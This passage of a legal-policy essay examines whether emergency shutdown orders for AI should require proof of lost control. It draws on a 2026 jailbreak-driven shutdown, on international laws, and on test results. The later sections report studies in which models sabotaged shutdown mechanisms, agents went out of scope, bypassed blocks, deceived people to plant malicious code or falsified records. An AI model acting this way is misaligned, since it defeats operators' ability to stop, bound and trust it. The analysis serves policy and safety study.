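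*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June imposing an export control. By the company's account, the letter's ban on foreign nationals applied inside and outside the United States and covered its own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the export control became a worldwide shutdown within hours. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that banning foreign employees might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

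The two sides disagreed about how serious that problem was. In the government's account, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had exposed a handful of minor software flaws that public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

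Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. If so, this weakens the case that capability alone explains the order. But the government could answer that it had seen a working jailbreak of Fable and asked the company to fix it. It is unclear from the public evidence which side described the jailbreak accurately.

The legal basis was as uncertain as the facts. The government used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter restricted foreign nationals from every country, although the rule it cited covers military-intelligence uses only in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models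 made possible. The essay also casts doubt on whether letting a foreigner send prompts to a model exports anything, since the user never sees the weights or the code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

Nobody alleged that Anthropic had lost control of the models, and the government did not claim that they had departed from their instructions on their own. The company could direct the models and withdraw them within hours, which is better evidence that it could stop them than most drills would provide. If the law had required proof of lost control, the government would have had no case, however dangerous the jailbreak was. Whether that would have been a good result depends on whose account of the jailbreak was right.

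Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government checked it. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable's worldwide return on 1 July. The shutdown ended because of evidence that the company had reduced the danger, although the letter's legal framework did not set that condition in advance.

Lieu and Moran said their bill addresses this episode too, but its emergency power seems unlikely to have applied. Fable had not sabotaged an instruction, killed anyone, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. A person had defeated its safeguards, whereas the bill's example of loss of control requires the system itself to alter its restrictions. Anthropic could already shut the models down, as the bill would have required.

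### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has the clearest emergency threshold of any AI law in force. Article 60 allows the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" if it is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

On its face, this requires only danger. But the exception might make control relevant. A company that had already confined a malfunctioning robot to an empty warehouse could argue that it had good cause to refuse, or that a shutdown was no longer necessary. Control would still not be a true element, because the company would have to raise the point and the agency would not have to disprove it from the start. Perez doubts that the power would work well in a real emergency, because every agency has it and no particular institution is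 responsible for using it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds a power to order a company to stop breaking its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

In Vietnam, developers and providers must suspend, recall or repair a system when it has a serious incident, and the responsible state agency may require a suspension or recall when necessary. As in the AI Kill Switch Act, the trigger is an event that has already happened, but the Vietnamese law does not distinguish between incidents in which somebody lost control and those in which a well-controlled system did harm. The state also has a temporary power to act before an incident, which covers systems that were already running when the law took effect in March 2026. During a transition of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, it may request suspension if it determines that such a system poses a risk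 of serious harm.

Perez finds only two risk triggers in his survey that do not depend on the regulated company's judgement: the Korean provision and this transitional Vietnamese power. Article 82 of the EU AI Act is arguably a third. Perez classes it among provisions that depend on a breach, but it applies to systems that comply with the Act.

### American laws that require a report

American states have defined lost control more precisely than any of these countries, but have attached weaker duties to their definitions. Office of the Governor of California (2025) describes California's SB 53 as a mechanism for reporting potential critical safety incidents, and the law gives the state no power to halt a model after it receives a report. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Both states can enforce the duty to report with a civil penalty.

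Both statutes include one incident that comes close to a test requiring both lost control and danger. A developer must report when a model "uses deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception concerns the system's self-control and, if it works, the operator's ability to know what the system is doing. The increased risk is the element of danger. The incident mentioned earlier, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, also combines the two elements.

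The deception clause treats testing more carefully than the federal bill does, excluding only deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If engineers test whether a model will lie to them and it does, the company doesn't have to report it. If they are testing the model's hacking skills and it deceives them about where it has been, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, and the company would have to report the deception if it shows the required increase in risk.

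It is less clear what the recipient is supposed to do with the report. In California the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York it goes to an office within the Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez objects that neither state ensures that the recipient has the expertise or legal power to intervene. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with reports and audits, not orders to stop a system.

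The federal government has not filled the gap. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for early access to new models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, recommends internal controls and outside audits, but Perez found nothing in it about halting a system. California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all versions of it they controlled, but the governor vetoed it.

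### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a report by state agencies and four outside experts. Under these recommendations, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

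Published accounts of the trigger differ. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. As described there, and unlike in the AI Kill Switch Act, both conditions are predictive, since a serious risk of losing control is enough.

Other accounts add a condition about the company. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go wrong. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the company would be responsible first for containing a fault, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act and there were a grave danger,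 such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack.

California's condition, that the company cannot or will not contain its system, comes closer to requiring proof of lost control than anything else in the laws and bills on stopping AI. But the state would never have to prove lost control, because refusal would be enough. A company that could contain its system but refuses still has control of it, like the delivery firm that left its rule-breaking scheduler running because deliveries were up. An operator could avoid an order by containing the danger, but not by proving that it could do so if it chose.

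In the Fable dispute, Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix or withdraw the model was irrelevant under export law but would have been relevant under this condition. The state would still have had to show an imminent catastrophic threat, and by Anthropic's account the jailbreak did not pose one.

An order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift a shutdown once the imminent danger had passed, according to UA.News. Al Bayan adds that independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. A model already running on independent servers is difficult to disable, according to the report.

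These are recommendations, not a bill. State legislators could not introduce a bill until they returned on 7 December, and its text may define the trigger differently from the press accounts. A separate proposed ballot initiative, summarised in the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, would let a new state commission issue emergency orders to address "imminent catastrophic harm". The commission could act on that danger alone, without proof of lost control, although companies would also have to submit plans for dealing with the loss of human control.

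### Other proposals in Congress

Federal proposals from the autumn of 2026 give little weight to whether anyone has lost control of a system. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. This standard depends on how dangerous a model is, so control matters only if it makes the model safer. The draft would also override state AI laws.

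The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict AI systems without requiring an official to find a particular system dangerous. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the act would pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. In the meantime, developers could not train or modify such systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released. The pause would depend on the size of the training run, so a developer's perfect record of control would make no difference. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September and Representative Greg Casar the House version a day later, and both went to committees.

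The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This is a test of capability, so the bill's permanent ban would apply to a system that met it even if the system obeyed every instruction.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on the most advanced models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster than Congress.

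Congress might override the law of a state that did so. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill with sponsors from both parties, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That could weaken the reports and tests on which California would base an emergency order, even if the state kept its power to issue one. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead preserve state laws more protective than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

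## Should lost control be required? The arguments and their objections

No prominent party to the debate over shutdown powers appears to have proposed requiring officials to prove both grave danger and lost control. Anyone assessing such a rule has to reconstruct the case for it, partly from the reasoning in *Crane* and partly from complaints about the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The people who complained wanted other protections, such as published standards and a right of appeal.

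The most plausible version of the rule would require an official to prove that a system is likely to cause grave harm and that its operator has lost control of it or has serious difficulty controlling it.

### The case for the requirement

#### 1. Predictions of danger catch too many harmless systems

A model that can find flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. If capability were enough to justify an order, nearly every advanced model would qualify. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) makes a similar complaint about jailbreaks. The company suspected that no developer could yet build a model that resists all of them, and argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. *Crane* responded to a similar worry about a diagnosis common in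 prison.

Mistaken orders also do harm, because an order against a model that finds software bugs takes it away from the people fixing them. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an early version of Mythos found them.

But also requiring proof of lost control would block orders against real dangers, such as a jailbroken model that helps someone build a weapon, as well as orders based on false alarms. A stricter test for danger would address false alarms more directly. Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that before the government restricts an American model, someone should have to show that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the same capability. That would have tested Anthropic's claim that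 other models could find the same flaws. But once several dangerous models are available, each developer can point to the others as a reason not to restrict its own.

A supporter of the control element could reply that people can only predict danger, but they can test control now by pressing the switch. This is an advantage over the human rule, since psychiatrists have no accepted test of the will. But the test helps only with dangers that would arise because the operator couldn't intervene. For example, a successful shutdown drill doesn't show whether a customer is using the model to make poison.

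In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that regulators often lack the information to regulate well. He says Anthropic once supported only transparency laws because the risks were so unclear. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and he wants qualified third parties to test the models. Such testing can improve predictions of danger without also requiring proof of lost control.

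#### 2. Ordinary duties and penalties can reach an operator that is in control

An operator that can stop its system can respond to a fine. On *Crane*'s reasoning, the state could therefore set rules, punish violations, and order containment or shutdown only when an operator is unable to comply.

Several sources propose such rules and penalties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its own legislative proposals, recommends a power to block deployments, as well as fines that are tied to global annual revenue and increase with repeated violations. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose fines of up to $2 million a day for violations other than disobeying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece by lawyers and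 technologists, opposes that bill and argues instead for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. None of these sources proposes requiring proof of lost control.

The comparison with ordinary punishment fails when the harm is catastrophic. The law can wait for a burglar's seventh burglary because each burglary does limited damage. But a fine can't undo thousands of deaths, and a company can't pay for damage that costs more than everything it owns. The threat of a fine also does little to restrain managers who believe their system is safe.

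Perez has some evidence that operators often fail to stop systems they could stop. He had language models from two rival laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. When a stop was possible but didn't happen in cases of harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, someone usually had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to do so. For vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or autonomously, the means of stopping them was usually missing. The 80 per cent probably overstates the problem, because a database of harms leaves out systems that companies stopped before they caused any. Still, the fraud and deepfake cases suggest that having the practical ability to stop a system often isn't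 enough to get it stopped.

One reply is that the law should give operators a clear duty, enforceable in court, to suspend any system they have reason to think is gravely dangerous. That would fill much of the gap Perez found. But a court enforcing that duty would be ordering a suspension because of danger alone, which the control element was supposed to prevent.

This premise holds for harms that money can repair. If an airline's chatbot promises refunds that don't exist, the airline can pay the customers and correct the chatbot. But the requirement of grave danger already excludes that case, so also requiring proof of lost control makes no difference.

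#### 3. An operator in control can remove the danger without a full stop

Some controls can halt only part of an AI system's activity. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce business MuleSoft, can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It blocks the credentials that an agent needs. MuleSoft claims that this works even against an agent that tries to evade it.

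Maldonado argues that the government should have used narrower measures in June. It could have disclosed the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it and escalated only if the fix failed. Even then, it could have put the ability to write exploits behind extra safeguards or limited the most capable models to certain customers. As evidence that this was possible, she points out that Mythos 5 returned under an arrangement giving roughly 100 vetted American institutions access.

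However, the official needs the power to impose a narrower measure if the company refuses to adopt it. If the law allowed orders only after control was lost, an operator in full control could refuse a shutdown and every milder alternative. So this premise supports matching the order to the danger, which the AI Kill Switch Act and California's November recommendations already require.

A narrower measure also requires the right kind of control. Anthropic, for example, had no way to cut off only its foreign users. The operator of a model also may not control the agents that use it. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent combines a model with a "harness", a small program that gives the model a memory and a role. If one company cuts off the harness, the harness can connect to another company's model and continue.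 Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, however, says in the same article that stopping AI in a single building or data centre could be trivially easy. Whether a measure short of a full stop would work therefore depends on where the agent's parts are running and how well each operator controls its own part.

A supporter could answer these objections by limiting the control element to shutdowns. An official could order containment on proof of danger alone, but could order a shutdown only if the operator couldn't or wouldn't make containment work. This resembles the contingent destruction order for dogs, and it is the best version of the requirement. But it isn't quite a requirement of lost control, because it also covers an operator that can contain its system but refuses to. It would also need an exception for emergencies. Maldonado prefers narrower remedies "absent a credible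 risk of catastrophic harm", which leaves room for an immediate shutdown when there is such a risk.

#### 4. A factual requirement restrains political and arbitrary use

The June directive gave critics good reason to worry about abuse. Rozenshtein called it "standardless" and noted that it came while Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to the selective use of export controls against "a disfavored firm" and warned that any future administration could use the same power without showing actual harm. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, called the order an escalation in "the politicization of AI", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

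Some of these worries also apply to a statutory power. Thierer told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to use the AI Kill Switch Act wrongly than to stop a cyberattack with it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would use such powers, what they would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

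Requiring proof of lost control could in principle make the power to order containment or shutdown harder to abuse. An official can call almost any powerful model a threat to national security, but she needs an incident or a failed test to prove that a company has lost control. The company can then dispute the claim with evidence, or show that it can stop the system.

The critics want limits and procedural safeguards rather than proof of lost control. Krikorian wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. Maldonado wants written notice, time to respond and an appeal. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set meaningful standards and define a process. Amodei would limit the power to four specified risks and include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

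Their protections may be better than a lost-control requirement, because "lost control" can be interpreted as loosely as "danger". OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems. An administration that disliked one of the two companies could act on that company's incident and ignore the other's. It could then use an accurate finding of lost control to justify the selective treatment that R Street objected to.

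But procedure alone isn't enough either, because a judge who reviews an order needs a definite question to answer, and "Is this a threat to national security?" is too vague to guide her much. Supporters of requiring proof of lost control are right that the law should make the official prove something specific that an outsider can check, but it could be something other than lost control. Maldonado proposes a standard way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, modelled on the system for ordinary software vulnerabilities, and a judge could ask whether the evidence supported the rating.

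Congress could also prevent abuse by withholding the power to order containment or shutdown. OpenAI's proposed framework would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release, but the centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that how strong this arrangement was would depend on the centre's capacity. Officials could hardly abuse such a limited power, but they could also do little about a developer that ignored an alarming result.

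### The case against the requirement

#### 1. A system under full control can still be catastrophic

Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that pose unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Only one of these is loss of control. A model that helps a customer design a pathogen may be following its instructions exactly, on servers its operator can switch off at once.

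Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. That possibility is a reason to examine the company's proposals carefully, but it doesn't make an obedient model less useful to someone building a weapon.

The operator may also be the person who intends the harm. Amodei imagines a fully automated army of drones obeying unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. The operator's control is then part of the danger, and requiring proof of lost control would protect the people giving the orders, because they would still control the drones.

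A defender of the requirement could broaden the definition of control to include what customers do with a system. Then a jailbreak would count as a loss of control, and the government might have met the requirement in June. But this would make the control element nearly redundant in misuse cases, because the same failed safeguard would prove both danger and lost control. Courts did something similar after *Crane*, when they inferred lack of control from the disorder that made a person dangerous. The broader definition also doesn't cover the drone army, because the person directing it intends the harm.

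Another answer is to leave misuse to other laws. The police can arrest the poisoner, and the operator can close his account. But a working jailbreak can spread to many users before anyone identifies the first. The other law used in June was also an export-control letter with no published standard. If a shutdown statute excluded misuse, an official worried about a jailbreak would have a strong reason to use that kind of letter again. People who objected to the letter should therefore prefer a statute that covers misuse and includes the protections they asked for.

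#### 2. Proof of lost control may arrive only after the harm

Perez finds that legal institutions can stop systems once harm is visible, but are much weaker against catastrophes that develop too quickly for a court or agency to build a record. Extra requirements lengthen that record. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, which argues that governments should have such switches, warns of another possible delay, since a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days just to reach the right people.

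Losses of control can also go unnoticed for a long time. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Congressman Ted Lieu’s website, describes an example. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. An official who needed evidence of lost control before acting might have waited months for evidence of incidents that had already happened.

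A rule requiring lost control is a bigger problem for open-weight models. Maldonado argues that the best time to intervene is before publication, when the developer still has complete control of the weights. The rule would therefore block an order until the developer could no longer carry it out.

The requirement need not mean that control has already been lost, however. Under *Crane*, serious difficulty in control is enough, and under California's November recommendations, a serious risk of losing it would be. If a company fails a shutdown drill, an official can prove weak control before any system escapes. This works well when there is time for a drill. In an emergency, the official would have to predict both the harm and the loss of control, so the requirement would lose the advantage of relying on a present fact instead of a forecast. American mining law similarly distinguishes imminent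 dangers from more distant ones.

Lieu and Moran use control differently, which avoids the delay. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a duty on developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. According to Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*, Moran argues that responsible governance requires that people remain able to control the technology they create. A regulator can enforce that duty before an emergency, when a company that fails a test still has time to correct the problem.

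#### 3. The operator holds the evidence, and the system may distort it

An outsider can sometimes prove danger by using the product. In June a third party reported a jailbreak to the government, which did not need Anthropic's internal records to act. But an outsider can't test a company's off switch or read its logs. The official therefore depends on the company more for proof of control than for proof of danger when a model is public. If the model has not been released, the company may hold nearly all the evidence of both.

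The obvious solution is to give officials access to the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would let them use audits, operational data, on-site inspections and forensic reviews to verify that a company had obeyed an order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Congress could allow similar inspections before an order is issued. Perez would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to order a stop.

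Access solves the problem of secrecy, but the records may be false. Perez contrasts AI agents with the Volkswagen cars that cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen's managers and engineers were responsible for that scheme, so investigators could look for them and question them. An agent, however, might falsify its own records without human involvement. Its operator could then disclose every log in good faith and still provide false evidence.

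Perez also cites theoretical results suggesting that engineers cannot guarantee through an agent's own design that it will accept being stopped. He concludes that regulators need external safeguards that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. By the same reasoning, a cloud company's record of which machines were running is more reliable evidence than the agent's own account, provided the agent could not also alter that record. The argument therefore remains strong against any rule that makes the official prove lost control, especially when she suspects that the system is deceiving its operator.

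#### 4. Operators would gain by not looking

Suppose two companies run similar agents, and an official has reason to think both are dangerous. One company tests monthly whether it can stop its agents, and records two failures. The other never tests. If the official has to prove lost control, she has evidence against only the first company, although the second may have less control.

This argument about a control element is a reconstruction. Maldonado comes closest to making it when she warns that companies may cooperate less and be less transparent about vulnerabilities if the government responds with recalls.

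However, her warning concerns an order based on danger, which suggests that the problem isn't unique to control. A company might also avoid looking for dangerous capabilities if finding one could lead to a shutdown. But outsiders can often discover what a public model can do, so the company gains less by not looking. With stop procedures, only the operator, or someone it lets in, can test whether they work.

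A legislature could remove much of the incentive to avoid testing through its definition of control. Operator control includes knowing what a system is doing, so a company that never checks has little control. If the law treated missing tests as evidence of poor control, a company that skipped them would have more reason to worry than one that ran them. Maldonado's proposal to keep reports of severe vulnerabilities confidential would also give companies less reason to avoid testing.

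Thierer's concern about minimum standards would remain. He told Reason that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's requirements and stop there. If the law listed five drills, operators might become very good at those five. Unannounced drills chosen by an independent inspector would be harder to prepare for.

#### 5. The liberty interest behind the human rule is absent

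Switching off an AI system takes away nothing like the liberty that *Crane* protects, unless some AI systems are persons. A mistaken order may also be easier to reverse. Fable was back within three weeks, whereas someone wrongly committed may be confined for decades.

The operator and its users do have their own interests. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it went offline. She expects careful buyers to respond by paying for backup systems or by keeping the best American models out of critical work. These effects would continue after the models returned. Thierer objects that a power to shut down communications technology threatens freedom of speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of that concern.

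These interests justify narrow orders, prompt hearings and clear conditions for restarting a system, but they don't depend on whether the operator has lost control. A hospital that relies on a model needs it just as much when the off switch is broken, and a shutdown that would silence lawful speech does so whether or not the switch works. The absence of a liberty interest doesn't prove that requiring lost control would be a mistake, but it removes the main reason for copying that requirement from commitment law.

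### Which premises survive, and for which dangers

Requiring proof of lost control fails for misuse and for harm that the operator chooses. In both cases the operator's control may be perfect, and the danger comes from what someone does with a system that follows instructions. The requirement also fails for open weights, because it would delay the order until after the weights are published.

Requiring proof of lost control is more defensible when the danger comes from the system's own conduct, for example when an agent keeps departing from its instructions but hasn't yet done serious harm. Good operator control makes such a system less dangerous, and an official who can test that control will make fewer mistakes than one who relies on predictions alone. If there is time for a test, a legislature could reasonably require the official to show, before ordering a long shutdown, that the operator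 cannot or will not contain the system. Danger should be enough for a short emergency containment order, because the official may have no time to test anything and the system may have falsified the records.

Two of the premises in favour of requiring lost control hold for every kind of danger, but in a weaker form. An official should use a narrower measure if it would remove the danger in time, and she should have to prove a specific fact that someone outside the government can check. Neither requires proof that anyone has lost control. The claims about overprediction and ordinary penalties apply to fewer cases. Overprediction supports testing control when the danger comes from the system's own conduct, and penalties can replace an order only when the harm is small enough for money to repair.

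## What tests can show about controllability

An official who must prove that a system is hard to control needs evidence before the system does serious harm, and tests can supply some of that evidence. Evaluators can measure whether the system stops when told to, keeps to its permitted tasks and targets, and tells the truth about what it did. These tests mainly measure the system's self-control, though false reports also make it harder for the operator to know what is happening.

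### Obeying an instruction to stop

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025, revised January 2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, reports the best-known experiments on stopping an AI model. Gruetzemacher cites them as part of the evidence that loss of control is a legitimate concern. The researchers gave a model a few simple maths problems to solve on a computer, and warned it partway through that the computer would shut down before it could finish. They then checked whether the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism.

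Results varied widely among the thirteen models tested in more than 100,000 runs. In the worst case, a model interfered in 97 per cent of runs despite explicit instructions not to. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for operators who rely on the system prompt to keep a system stoppable.

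Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected to the early results because the models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Schlatter and his colleagues replied with further experiments using clearer instructions. Resistance fell, but some models still interfered with the shutdown.

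Both sides seem partly right. Ambiguity explains much of the effect, and a model that guesses wrongly between two conflicting instructions has not shown that it would disobey a clear one. But ambiguity can't explain interference that continues after an explicit prohibition. An official should therefore ask for the results with the clearest stop instruction, since an operator would presumably use that one in an emergency.

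### How many clean runs are enough

A company might report that its system obeyed a stop instruction in all 300 test runs, but a system that fails only occasionally could produce the same record by luck.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it a 95 per cent upper bound, which is a statistical convention, not a legal standard of proof.

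For 300 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. A system that fails once in a hundred runs would complete all 300 without a failure about one time in twenty, so the company's record can't safely exclude a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the system handles 10,000 jobs a day, that rate would mean 100 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean runs.

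The calculation also depends on the runs resembling the situations the system will face. If engineers send the same command during the same task 300 times, what they learn applies mostly to that task. And if one run can affect the next, the runs are not independent, and the company has less evidence than it would from the same number of independent runs.

### Keeping to the authorised scope

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered how much these assumptions matter while comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while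 trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Even if those had all been independent runs of one model, the upper bound on its rate would be about 7 per cent.

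The 19 actions were not all independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The results therefore don't show 19 separate decisions to break the rules, or that Mythos 5 would misbehave in 21 per cent of runs elsewhere.

It is also unclear how far the agents broke any rules they had been given. According to OpenAI (2026), which describes the same tests, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not told them what else they could do with it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within its scope. But AISI found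 that some agents went out of scope even when they had all the instructions they needed.

AISI then designed a test of this kind of behaviour and ran it on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The test placed the model in a difficult simulated hacking exercise, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every computer and website, so no real systems were at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on third-party software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

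OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing, 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs). The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. A court would need to know which explanation is right before relying on either figure.

AISI's instructions in those 499 runs did not mention whether the internet was in scope. The card also reports that when AISI ruled it out more explicitly, Astra went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4 per cent. The clearer instruction therefore cut the failure rate about thirtyfold. By the same method as before, the upper bound on the new rate is about 1.3 per cent.

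Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In some of these cases, it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply did not give Astra permission, just as a manager's out-of-office message does not give an employee permission to spend money.

OpenAI's own tests gave a more favourable picture of Astra. The table gives the share of runs in which each model failed.

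| Situation in OpenAI's test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated safety check has refused a command | Retrying the command or trying to bypass the check | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access restriction blocks a task | Looking for another way to do it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has a tempting target outside its scope | Attacking that target | 55.4% | 0% |
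| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office tasks, with a policy on when to ask the user | An unintended outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. The third was a response to the Hugging Face incident and used two planted targets.

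Astra did better than Sol on every row but worse in AISI's simulations. Both results can be true because OpenAI's hacking test checked whether a model would attack a target near its assigned task, while AISI's checked whether it would attack other people's software on the internet. A model may have learned to leave one kind of target alone without learning the general rule. OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero on the planted targets does not establish that it would respect every boundary in real use. A single "scope compliance rate" offered to a court would average over situations that may have little in common.

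Scope violations have occurred at more than one company and in more than one test. AISI had already reported in July that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6 per cent of tests.

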